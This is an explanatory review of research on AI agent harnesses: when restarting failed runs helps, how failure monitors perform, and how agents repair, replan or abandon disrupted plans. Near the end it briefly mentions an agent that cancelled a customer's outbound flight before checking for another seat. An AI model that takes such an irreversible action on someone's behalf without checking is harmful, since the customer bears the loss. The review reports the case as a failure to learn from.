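A failure monitor estimates *C* but not *R*, so its accuracy doesn't determine whether restarts help. Jain and Vedam show that restarting the runs flagged by a monitor that is right 90% of the time can lower the success rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 35. For example, suppose 500 of 1,000 runs would succeed if continued, and the monitor flags 50 of those and 450 of the runs that would fail. Restarting all the flagged runs loses 50 successes. If none of the restarts succeeds, the success rate falls by 5 points. If 10% succeed, it stays the same. If 80% succeed, the restarts add 400 successes, for a net gain of 35 points.

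### When restarts help a randomised algorithm

The theory of restarts comes from the study of programs that make random choices. *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* (Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman, 1993) studies programs that always return a correct answer but take an unpredictable time to find it. Whether restarting such a program helps depends on how its chance of finishing on the next step changes as it runs.

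Restarts can help a lot if the chance of finishing on the next step falls as a run goes on. Suppose half of all runs finish in exactly 10 steps and the rest never finish. With 30 steps available, a single run succeeds 50% of the time, while at least one of three independent 10-step runs succeeds 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the time.

If the chance rises, restarts do harm. When every run takes exactly 25 steps, restarting at step 10 guarantees failure.

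If a run has the same probability *h* of finishing at every step, its running time is memoryless, and restarting gains nothing. With *r* steps left, the current run and a new one both succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *h*)ʳ, because the steps already taken haven't brought the answer closer and aren't a sign that the run is stuck. Restarting lowers the chance of success if setting up the new run uses part of the remaining budget.

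After 11 steps, a harness that only counts steps can't distinguish a run that will finish at step 25 from one that will never finish. Jain and Vedam prove that no rule can make the best choice in both cases if its only information is that the run hasn't succeeded yet.

When the distribution of running times is known, the best strategy is to restart every run at the same cutoff. If *F*(*k*) is the probability of finishing within *k* steps, the expected total time with cutoff *c* is

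[1/*F*(*c*)] × Σ (1 − *F*(*k*)), summed from *k* = 0 to *c* − 1

The sum is the average length of an attempt, and 1/*F*(*c*) is the average number of attempts. When half the runs finish in 10 steps, a cutoff of 10 gives an average of 2 × 10 = 20 steps.

For an unknown distribution, Luby and colleagues devised a universal schedule with run lengths of 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each extension repeats the whole sequence so far, then adds a run twice as long as the longest one. The first 15 runs include eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8, so each length gets eight steps in total. Whatever the best cutoff is, the schedule spends a reasonable share of its time on runs of about that length. Its expected time is at most the best cutoff's expected time multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of that time.

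That guarantee is of little use to an agent with a tight cap. If the unit is one model call and the cap is 30 calls, the longest run in the schedule gets six calls. The programming agents that Cim and colleagues studied first changed the source code at a median step of 9 to 45, depending on the model and benchmark. A larger unit would help, but choosing one requires some knowledge of how long the task takes, and the schedule was meant to work without that knowledge. The theory also assumes that the program will eventually find an answer and recognise it, which an agent may not do.

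### Why a second attempt often fails too

A harness usually doesn't know how hard a task is, and a failure is evidence that it is hard. Suppose an agent solves half of its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its overall success rate is 50%, but a second attempt after a failure succeeds much less often, because 90% of the failures come from the hard tasks. The chance is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%

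Two attempts therefore solve 59% of the tasks, compared with 75% if the attempts were independent. After two failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds falls to 11%.

An agent's success rate can differ widely between real tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe two tasks from the web framework Django that the same agent attempted ten times each. It solved one of them nine times and the other once.

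The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures how strongly outcomes cluster by task. It is 0 if every task has the same success rate and 1 if each task either always succeeds or always fails. With an average success rate of *m*, a second attempt after a failure succeeds with probability

*m* × (1 − *ρ*)

In the example, *ρ* is 0.64, which gives 0.5 × 0.36 = 18% again. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger clustering in four large sets of programming runs, with *ρ* from 0.71 to 0.82. In the largest set, where *ρ* is about 0.80 and the agent succeeded in 48% of runs, the formula gives a chance of only about 10%.

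A larger budget helps some models more than others. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) tested two small models on solving mathematics problems from scratch. When the budget increased from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, the share of problems that Ministral-3 solved reliably rose from 0% to 79%, while Gemma-4's stayed at 10–12%. A restart that reduces the remaining budget would hurt a model like Ministral-3 but make little difference to one like Gemma-4.

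Bulut also compared continuing a partial solution with starting again, giving fresh attempts as many tokens as the partial solution and its continuation combined. Continuing still did better in all nine exact comparisons. The comparison covered only partial solutions that Ministral-3 could already complete at least three-quarters of the time, which limits how far the result generalizes.

If a harness has many tasks and can check the answers automatically, it can also spend the tokens on a different task. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the difficulty of each task is unknown and attempts are independent, the best policy is to try every task once before retrying any that failed. In the example with tasks that have 90% and 10% success rates, staying with each task until it is solved takes an average of 5.6 attempts per success, compared with two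 for moving on after each attempt while new tasks remain.

### A replay of 147,002 runs

Srinivasan and colleagues tested restarts on 147,002 recorded runs of agents fixing software issues. The runs came from two public collections and covered four combinations of model and harness. The main decision point was at 20,000 tokens, when nearly all the runs were still going. In the largest set, the agent had already run a test by then in 88% of runs and had edited code in 33%.

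At that point, none of the three methods the researchers tried predicted which attempts at a task would succeed. The methods were counts of the agent's actions, a model trained only to separate successes from failures on the same task, and a small language model adapted from an existing failure monitor. Each had a within-task AUC of about 0.50, which is chance level. Sorting the tasks by difficulty made no difference. In the largest set, the AUC for action counts rose to 0.54 at 40,000 tokens and 0.56 at 60,000, but 77% of the runs had ended by 60,000 tokens.

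The researchers then replayed the runs with restarts. When a rule stopped a run at 20,000 tokens, they replaced it with another recorded attempt by the same agent at the same task. The replacement counted as a success only if it solved the task within the remaining budget, which was 55,000 tokens under a 75,000-token cap.

A simple statistical model predicted each run's chance of success from the issue's text and the agent's actions. The learned rule stopped the runs with the lowest predicted chance, while the random rule stopped the same number of runs at random. The table gives success rates under the 75,000-token cap when each rule stopped about half of the active runs.

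| Harness and model | Continue | Learned restarts | Random restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% |

Continuing did best in all four settings. Learned restarts beat random ones by up to 1.98 percentage points, but did slightly worse in two of the settings.

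The full comparison covered 224 configurations, which were all the combinations of two restart rules, four settings, four caps and seven thresholds. Continuing solved more tasks and used fewer tokens than restarting in 216 of them, and seven were ties. In the remaining one, restarting raised the success rate by 0.003 points and used an average of 376 more tokens per run.

Half of these configurations had caps of 30,000 or 50,000 tokens, which left a replacement run with 10,000 or 30,000. At least 91% of runs needed more than that, so these configurations were almost certain to favour continuing. But continuing also did better in 111 of the 112 configurations with the two larger caps.

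This follows from the restart condition. If the first 20,000 tokens don't help predict which attempts will succeed, the current run is about as likely to succeed as any other attempt that starts with the full budget. A new run has the same ability but 20,000 fewer tokens, and it has to use some of those to explore the project again, so it can't be expected to do better. With SWE-agent and Qwen3.5, average token use was 69,900 with learned restarts and 68,100 without restarts.

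### How a rule can beat random restarts without recognising bad runs

A restart rule can beat random restarts even when its predictions are no better than chance at telling apart runs of the same task, because the predictions can still be used to select which tasks to interrupt.

In an invented example, an agent makes ten runs of an easy task and ten of a hard one. Runs that continue succeed 90% of the time on the easy task and 10% on the hard one. Restarted runs have fewer tokens left, so they succeed 60% of the time on the easy task and 5% on the hard one. A random rule that restarts five runs of each task loses 5 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.05 = 1.75 successes on average, while a rule that restarts all ten hard runs loses only 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. The second rule looks better because each restart of a hard run lowers the chance of success by only 5 percentage points, compared with 30 for an easy run, but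 continuing every run would be better than either rule.

Srinivasan and colleagues separated the two effects exactly. For each run, let *v* be the replacement's chance of success minus the result of continuing, and let *D* be the learned rule's probability of stopping the run minus the random rule's. If *D*ₜ and *v*ₜ are the averages over the active runs of a task, then

learned − random = mean of *D*ₜ*v*ₜ + mean of (*D* − *D*ₜ)(*v* − *v*ₜ)

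where both means are over all runs, and runs that ended before the decision point count as zero. The first term is the gain from choosing which tasks to interrupt. The second is the gain from choosing the right runs within a task.

In the setting with the 1.98-point gain, 1.75 points came from choosing which tasks to restart. Choosing which runs to restart contributed between −0.11 and +0.24 points across the four settings. Where learned restarts did worse than random ones, they were more concentrated on tasks where restarting did more harm. A developer who compares a monitor only with random stopping can therefore mistake a less harmful rule for a useful one.

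These results come from recorded runs of openly available models, and the replay tested restarts at only one decision point. Monitors that read a model's internal activations or get feedback from tests might do better. Showing that restarts help on a particular task also takes a lot of data. Jain and Vedam ran 194 attempts at 19 issues from the mathematics library SymPy, and an apparent gain of 2.3 points from restarting depended on a single failed run. With a second model, restarting lowered success by 42 points. None of their 103 comparisons between restarting and continuing had enough data to show with confidence which was better.

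### Offering the abandoned edits to the next attempt

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* reports better results from a different kind of restart. Its monitor, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, reads the issue, the agent's last eight steps and the latest step that changed the code. During training, it also learned to predict how many of the originally failing tests the code would pass at each point. Runs last at most 100 steps, and the monitor can't raise an alarm in the first 20.

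When used only to stop runs, the monitor saved 20.4% of tokens for Qwen3.6-27B at a setting meant to lose 5% of successful runs. A rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4%. Much of the monitor's accuracy may still come from identifying hard tasks. When at most 15% of successful runs could be lost, it detected 58% of failing runs, while a version without the agent's recent steps as input detected 45%.

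For restarts, the researchers used looser settings that stop more runs. After an alarm, the system waits for the agent's edits to settle and saves them. The same model then starts again with the original code, an empty history and a fresh budget. It gets a command for viewing, applying or removing the old edits, and a warning in its prompt that they may be correct, incomplete or wrong. The researchers didn't give it a written summary of the old attempt because they had noticed that summaries biased the new attempt toward the old one's faulty reasoning.

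The next table shows results at a setting meant to stop 25% of the runs that would have succeeded. Extra tokens are relative to runs without a monitor.

| Model | Success, no restart | Success, cold restart | Success, edits offered | Extra tokens, cold restart | Extra tokens, edits offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.2% | 49.8% | 52.0% | 12.1% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.6% | 66.8% | 71.8% | 18.2% | 43.8% |
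| Gemma4-31B | 62.2% | 63.6% | 65.2% | 9.8% | 36.9% |

Based on the percentages published for Qwen3.6-27B, out of 500 runs, the gain came from the 114 stopped by the monitor that would have failed. The monitor also stopped 80 that would have succeeded.

| | Cold restart | Edits offered |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs recovered, out of 114 | 23 | 33 |
| Successful runs lost, out of 80 | 22 | 7 |
| Net gain | 1 | 26 |

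Offering the edits produced 25 more successes than a cold restart. Of these, 15 came from runs that the monitor should have left alone, so the edits helped largely by reducing the harm from false alarms. An interrupted run may already contain the right fix, or most of it. In Cim and colleagues' study, the agent's first edit was already correct in 38–82% of the runs that reached a correct patch.

The cold restarts also show that outcomes cluster by task. A fresh attempt succeeded 20% of the time when the original run would have failed and about 73% of the time when the original run would have succeeded.

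With Qwen3.6-27B, each additional success took as many tokens as about 8.4 ordinary runs, whereas the agent normally needs about 1.5 runs per success. Some of the extra tokens are used because the old run continues until its edits settle. A setting meant to stop 10% of successful runs needed fewer extra tokens, raising success to 69.8% and token use by 30.3%.

The advantage over a cold restart was statistically significant for Qwen3.6-27B and for the three models combined, but not for either of the other two models alone. Even the significant results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the tests treated the 500 runs as independent. The runs were five attempts at each of 100 tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome.

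### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies tested different kinds of restart, and their results are compatible.

| | Cold restart | Restart with the old edits |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh budget for the retry | Little change: 66.6% to 66.8% | Improvement: 66.6% to 71.8% |
| One budget for both attempts | Worse than continuing in 216 of 224 configurations | Not tested |

The percentages are for Qwen3.6-27B. Where the designs overlap, the studies roughly agree. Srinivasan and colleagues also ran their replay without a cap, and restarting then left the expected success rate on a task about the same. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* found that cold restarts gained 0.2 to 2.6 points, depending on the model and setting. The larger gains could be due to chance or to the monitor having some ability to recognise bad runs.

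Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues point out that the timing of the alarms may also matter, because the 20-step wait in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* gives its monitor more evidence about the run. Waiting leaves less budget for the retry if both attempts share a cap, but not if the retry gets a fresh budget. The paper doesn't report within-task AUC, although its 11 recorded runs per task would make that possible.

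The evidence lacks a comparison between continuing and restarting with the old edits when both have the same total number of tokens. Either approach could do better. The edits might save the new agent from repeating work, but it would still have to read the code and check the edits with a reduced budget. AgentRewind's experiments don't answer this question because the runs had no token limit.

More than half of the advantage over cold restarts came from runs the monitor stopped by mistake. A developer therefore can't yet tell how much of the improvement requires a monitor and how much would come from giving any agent a clean history and its unfinished work. A fair test would also include random restarts that keep the edits.

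## Repairing the plan, replanning or abandoning the goal

An agent whose travel plan fails can restart, repair the plan, replan from the current state or abandon the trip.

Repairing a plan isn't always easier than replanning. According to Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, Nebel and Koehler proved in 1995 that reusing an old plan is, in the worst case, no easier than planning from scratch, and that changing as little as possible can be strictly harder. The added difficulty comes from having to find a working plan that is close to the old one, rather than any plan that works.

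Repair's advantage over replanning is that it keeps most of the original plan. In a 2006 study by Fox, Gerevini, Long and Serina, which Tewari also summarises, repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions on one set of delivery problems, while replanning changed 66.0%. Fox and colleagues call this closeness to the original plan "plan stability".

Stability matters because people and other agents act on a plan once they have seen it. A manager may have approved the fare, and a colleague may have booked a room in the same hotel. Somebody then has to check or rearrange something after every change. Changing a plan that nobody else has seen makes no extra work for others.

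This favours repair only if more changes mean more work. If the manager has to reapprove the whole itinerary after any change, repair and replanning create the same amount of work for the manager.

### A threshold for switching from repair to replanning

Tewari, who works for an investment firm that specialises in AI, turns these considerations into a decision rule. The paper is theoretical and reports no new experiments with agents.

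Suppose the plan has *n* actions left, and a disruption forces the agent to recheck a share *d* of them, which Tewari calls the effective depth of the damage. The best plan still available is worth *V*, and abandoning the goal, for example by handing it to a person, is worth *W*. The payoffs are

repair: *V* − Δ(*d*) − *c*ᴿ(*d*) − *σ* × *δ*ᴿ(*d*) × *n*

replanning: *V* − *c*ᴾ − *σ* × *δ*ᴾ × *n*

abandonment: *W*

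Here *c* is the effort of working out the revision, Δ is how much worse the repaired plan is than the best new one, and *δ* is the number of changes per remaining action. The stability price, *σ*, is how much each change disrupts other people and agents. Repair takes more effort, loses more plan quality and causes more disruption as the damage gets deeper, while for replanning all three stay the same at any depth. Repair is therefore better when the damage is shallow, and if replanning becomes better at some depth, it stays better at every greater depth.

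Tewari's baseline numbers are *n* = 30, *V* = 40, *c*ᴾ = 3, *δ*ᴾ = 0.8, *c*ᴿ = 6*d*^1.2, Δ = 8*d*^1.5 and *δ*ᴿ = 0.25*d*. The two payoffs are equal when

6*d*^1.2 + 8*d*^1.5 + 7.5*σd* = 3 + 24*σ*

If changes to the plan don't affect others, the right side is 3. At *d* = 0.32 the left side is 1.53 + 1.45 = 2.98, so the agent should switch from repairing to replanning when it would have to recheck about 32% of the plan. With a stability weight of 0.25, the right side is 9. At *d* = 0.65 the left side is 3.58 + 4.19 + 1.22 = 8.99, so the agent should keep repairing until it would have to recheck about 65% of the plan.

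These numbers are illustrative, and Tewari didn't fit them to data. The more useful result is how the threshold changes as planning takes fewer resources. If producing a new plan takes no resources and changes don't burden others, the threshold falls to zero and the agent should replan after every disturbance. If planning takes no resources but the stability price is 0.25, the threshold is still about 0.48. Tewari therefore advises developers to explicitly penalize an agent for each change it makes to a plan, because otherwise easier planning will lead it to rewrite plans that other people rely on.

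### How damage spreads through a plan

One broken action can affect many others. A replacement flight may arrive later, which rules out the museum visit and then the dinner near the museum. Tewari counts every action that depends on the broken one, directly or through other actions. If each action is equally likely to break, the average number to recheck is

1 + *R*/*n*

where *R* is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other. In a plan of 30 actions that each depend on the one before, *R* is 435, so a break affects 15.5 actions on average, a depth of 0.52. With three independent chains of ten actions, *R* is 135 and the average is 5.5 actions, a depth of 0.18.

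With the baseline numbers, replanning is the better response to damage of average depth in the single chain if changes don't burden others, but repair is better at a stability penalty of 0.25. In the plan with three chains, repair is better in both cases. The count of damaged steps is an upper limit, because a substitute flight with the same arrival time would leave the rest of the day intact.

Measuring the damage also takes work, so it is worth doing only if the result could change the decision. If disruptions almost always wreck the whole plan, the agent can replan without checking, provided a new plan is worth more than giving up.

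A repair can fail because it starts in the wrong place. *Repair the Core, Not the Symptom* (Song and Cai, 2027) compares correcting the step with the largest visible error, correcting a connected group of steps that passes errors on to later ones, and giving the whole plan to a model. On synthetic plans, correcting the group worked as well as giving a model the whole plan and used as little as about a seventh of the tokens per successful repair. The synthetic plans include the estimate of each step's error that the method needs, but real runs often don't.

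### When abandonment wins

Abandoning the goal is the best choice when it is worth more than either repairing the plan or replanning. Suppose the agent abandons the goal by handing the task to a person, and that this is worth 30. A new plan is worth 37 − 24*σ* on Tewari's baseline numbers, where *σ* is the stability price, so it is worth less than 30 once *σ* exceeds about 0.29. Above that value, instead of replanning, the agent should repair the plan if the damage is shallow and abandon the goal if it is deep.

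At a stability price of 0.5, for example, a new plan is worth only 25, while a repaired one is worth more than 30 up to a depth of about 0.64. These values could describe a conference trip for ten people, where moving one dinner is worth the trouble. If most of the schedule has collapsed, the organiser may prefer to take over rather than receive a new schedule that everyone has to approve.

The basic model assumes that a working plan exists and that replanning finds the best one, which an LLM agent can't take for granted. In an extended version, replanning succeeds with probability *q*, and the agent abandons the goal if it fails. When changes cost others nothing, the expected payoff of replanning is

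−3 + 40*q* + 30(1 − *q*) = 27 + 10*q*

This exceeds 30 only if *q* is above 30%. The agent therefore still needs a realistic estimate of its own chances, and agents tend to overestimate them.

### Disrupted travel plans

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) is the closest experimental test of the model. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues took travel itineraries that a user had already accepted and made flights, hotels or attractions unavailable. Of the 500 cases with a single disruption, 125 became infeasible because the user required a particular hotel. Another 200 cases had two or three disruptions at once, and all were solvable.

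The study compared replanning, repair and local editing. In replanning, an LLM extracted the user's requirements and a constraint solver built a new itinerary without trying to keep it close to the old one. Repair used IPyHOPPER, a program with no LLM that represented the itinerary as a tree of tasks and subtasks. It replaced the broken branch and moved up to a larger one if that failed. In local editing, an LLM directly added, replaced or deleted items in the itinerary.

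The table shows the results, with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the LLM. Success on single disruptions includes correctly reporting that a case is infeasible.

| | Replanning | Repair program | Local editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, one disruption | 97.0% | 96.8% | 87.8% |
| Success, several disruptions | 93.0% | 89.0% | 67.0% |
| Changes per successful revision, one disruption | 6.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Changes per successful revision, several disruptions | 9.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
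| Tokens per case, one disruption | 1,369 | 0 | 23,469 |
| Tokens per case, several disruptions | 1,594 | 0 | 67,631 |

No method was best at everything, and how well replanning worked depended heavily on the model. With DeepSeek V4 Flash or Qwen 3.8 Flash, replanning succeeded on 84–86% of cases with several disruptions, compared with 89% for the repair program. Which method recognised more infeasible cases also depended on the model. Of the 125 infeasible cases, DeepSeek recognised 85 when replanning and all of them when editing, while Qwen recognised 123 when replanning and only 60 when editing.

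Replanning with Gemini did better than the repair program when there were several disruptions, as Tewari's model predicts for deeper damage. The evidence is weak, though, because the lead was only eight cases out of 200. The repair program also reached its 300-second time limit in 12 cases, so a longer limit might have removed the difference.

Even if replanning's lead is real, a small cost for each change to the itinerary would cancel it. Suppose a valid itinerary is worth *V* and each change costs *s*. Leaving out computing costs, replanning is worth 0.93 × (*V* − 9.07*s*) on average and repair is worth 0.89 × (*V* − 2.23*s*). Replanning is better only if *s* is below about 0.6% of *V*, or roughly $6 per change on a trip worth $1,000.

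The token counts fit Tewari's model less well. The model assumes that repair takes less computation when the damage is shallower, but local editing used 17 times as many tokens as replanning after one disruption and 42 times as many after several. Even for a small change, an LLM probably has to read the available alternatives and most of the itinerary. Replanning also used unusually few tokens here because a solver did most of it. Tewari acknowledges that when an LLM does the repair, the computation required may hardly vary with the damage.

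The solver was also free to ignore the old itinerary, which exaggerates the difference in stability. A planner told to stay close to the old plan would probably make fewer changes.

### Replanning on live websites

A new plan can work better even if it looks less like a plan a person would write. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) tested agents on 104 tasks on live websites. A planner lists subgoals, an executor clicks and types, and a checker judges whether the agent has achieved each subgoal. If a subgoal keeps failing, the planner gets one chance to replan. It can keep the completed subgoals and plan the rest, or write a new plan from scratch. Either way, the website stays as the agent left it.

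After replanning, the agents completed more subgoals and tasks, even though their plans matched human-written ones less closely. With the main model, GPT-5 nano, the share of human-written steps with an exact counterpart in the agent's plan fell from 60.6% to 56.1%. When the planner wrote in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, the share fell from 67.7% to 59.0%. The agents had explored the website by the time they replanned, which probably helped them write plans they could carry out.

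Part of the fall in similarity may come from how the researchers measured it. If the planner kept its earlier progress, it was prompted to list only the remaining steps, so completed steps could count as missing. The share of missing steps rose from 2.2% to 14.5% in PDDL plans but barely changed in ordinary-language plans. The gain in success is also hard to interpret, because replanning gave the agent extra actions as well as a new plan.

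Many failures had little to do with the plan. Even with plans based on expert annotations and corrected by hand, GPT-5 nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks. In one run, it had to find deals for an amusement park, and it tried and failed three times to select the park from a menu. A new plan could avoid the menu by going to the park's own page, as the human plan did, but it wouldn't help an agent that keeps clicking the wrong thing whichever plan it follows. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the most trouble carrying out individual steps, gained very little from replanning.

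### Broken tools with and without a detour

An agent with a broken tool has to find out whether there is another way to do the task. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 400 tasks from 270 simulated tools and made selected tools fail while the agent was working. Some failures were temporary, so the agent only had to retry. Others were permanent. Depending on the task, the agent could then use a substitute for the broken tool, had to switch to a different sequence of tools, or had no alternative and had to stop and report the failure.

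The researchers ran every task with two prompts. In the standard prompt, they told the agent to complete every part of the task. In the other, they warned that tools might fail and told the agent to stop and explain if no available approach worked. The table gives success rates for four of the nine models when a tool failed permanently with an error message. Each cell shows the rate with the standard prompt first, then the rate with the warning.

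| Model | No alternative, must stop | Substitute available | Different sequence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5% → 39% | 68% → 75% | 38% → 41% |
| GLM-5.1 | 3% → 16% | 67% → 69% | 28% → 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% → 21% | 55% → 70% | 23% → 35% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3% → 16% | 39% → 51% | 18% → 15% |

The models were fairly good at repairing a plan by swapping one tool for another, but much worse at replanning a whole stretch of the task. Longer tasks explain little of the gap, because when nothing failed, each model's success rates on the two kinds of task differed by at most eight percentage points.

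Stopping was hardest for agents. The low scores with the standard prompt are partly due to its wording, since its instructions were not to skip anything and didn't mention stopping. Permission to stop helped every model in the table and raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 9% to 60%. Even then, most of the models kept calling tools or otherwise mishandled the failure in most of these tasks. Agents also gave up too soon. In one task, an agent stopped when a source of share prices failed, although another was available.

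Agents often didn't notice a failure that came without an error message, so they couldn't choose between repairing the plan and replanning. In some runs, the broken tool returned plausible-looking data with an obvious fault, such as a negative price. Even with the warning, agents recovered from only about 28% of these failures when they were temporary, compared with 81% when there was an error message. For permanent failures, the rates were about 18% and 38%.

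### When to stop repairing

Some harnesses use a checker, often another model, to find errors the agent has missed. The agent writes a solution and repairs it each time the checker rejects it. An unreliable checker can reject a correct solution, then accept a wrong one after the agent's repair.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, derive a rule for ending such a loop. Let *b* be the probability that the current solution is correct, *α* the probability that a repair fixes a wrong solution, and *β* the probability that a repair breaks a correct one. One more repair changes the chance of having a correct solution by

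(1 − *b*) × *α* − *b* × *β*

The agent should stop once this is zero or less, which happens when *b* reaches *α*/(*α* + *β*).

For example, if repairs fix 30% of wrong solutions and break 10% of correct ones, the agent should stop once the probability that its solution is correct reaches 75%. Suppose this probability starts at 60%, and the checker accepts 80% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. If the checker accepts the solution, the probability rises to 0.48/(0.48 + 0.12) = 80%, and the agent should stop. If the checker rejects it, the probability falls to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.28) = 30%, and the agent should repair. The checker's reliability affects the estimated probability but not the 75% threshold.

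The stopping point varies a lot. Wu and colleagues measured it at 95% in a favourable setting and 29% in one where they had deliberately mismatched the prompt. A fixed rule such as "repair until 90% sure" would therefore stop too early in the first setting and too late in the second.

The next table gives the share of correct final answers on school mathematics problems. The calibrated rule estimates the probabilities from earlier examples and from eight checks of each solution. The cautious fallback replaces the current best solution, without estimating them, only if a new one gets at least five more of the eight votes.

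| Setting | No repair | Always five repairs | Calibrated rule | Cautious fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, favourable | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, stress test | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, stress test | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

In the Qwen stress test, the calibrated rule beat a policy of always making five repairs by 60.6 points, but that policy ignores the checker's verdict and is easy to beat. The rule's lead over making no repairs could be due to chance. Stopping when most votes were favourable gave 69.0%.

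The rule failed with Llama because its checker accepted correct and wrong solutions at almost the same rate, so the votes gave hardly any information about which solutions were correct. A developer should test a checker on solutions already known to be right or wrong before letting it control a loop. The models were small and older, and the conditions were artificial, so the damage rates may not apply to current agents.

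The study also compared repeated repair with independent attempts. Two repairs raised accuracy from 45% to 87%, but after the researchers introduced the mismatched prompt, it fell to 12% by the sixth round. Independent attempts with the same budget, which don't inherit errors from the previous round as repairs do, stayed between 47% and 85%.

Tewari includes a similar effect in a version of the threshold model with repeated disruptions. Each repair adds "patch debt", a penalty that lasts until the agent writes a new plan. If the debt can grow large enough, the agent should eventually stop patching and replan. Tewari assumes that repairs add debt rather than deriving it, and some repairs might simplify a plan.

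### Replanning compared with a reset

A new plan doesn't undo anything the agent has already done. Replanning and resetting therefore solve different problems.

| What went wrong | Replanning from the current state | Reset |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own actions led to a dead end | Can't help | Can help if the environment allows it |
| The history contains a wrong conclusion | May repeat the error, because the planner reads the same history | Helps if it clears the context |
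| A flight or tool has become unavailable | Can find a way around it | Doesn't bring it back |
| The agent has done something irreversible | Can build on the result | Can't undo it, and the agent may repeat it |
| The task is infeasible | Can't help | Can't help |

In Sokoban, no new plan can free a box stuck in a corner that isn't a goal square, but restarting the level puts the box back where it started. After a flight is cancelled, the agent can solve the problem by replanning but not by restarting. If it clears its history and returns to the original request, the flight is still cancelled, and the agent may choose that flight again because it no longer has a record of the cancellation.

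The agent that cancelled a customer's outbound flight before checking for a seat on the next one had no way to reset, but it could still have replanned. For example, it could have looked for a later flight or an aisle seat and asked the customer to choose.

None of the three experiments on disrupted plans and tools compares replanning with resetting the environment. In the travel study, nobody had started the trip, so the current state was also the initial one. The web agents could discard their plan but not undo their changes to the website. The permanent tool failures would have continued after a reset.

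The nearest comparison is the AgentRewind experiment, in which agents rescued more failed runs when they could restore earlier files and context than when they could only continue. This suggests that some runs needed to return to an earlier state as well as a new plan. However, the sample favours rewinding because the researchers chose runs in which continuing had already failed.

A reset without a better plan can be just as useless, as when GPT-5.6 Sol kept restarting into the same dead ends on LongPuzzleBench. An agent that resets because of its own mistake must also change the part of the plan that caused the mistake.
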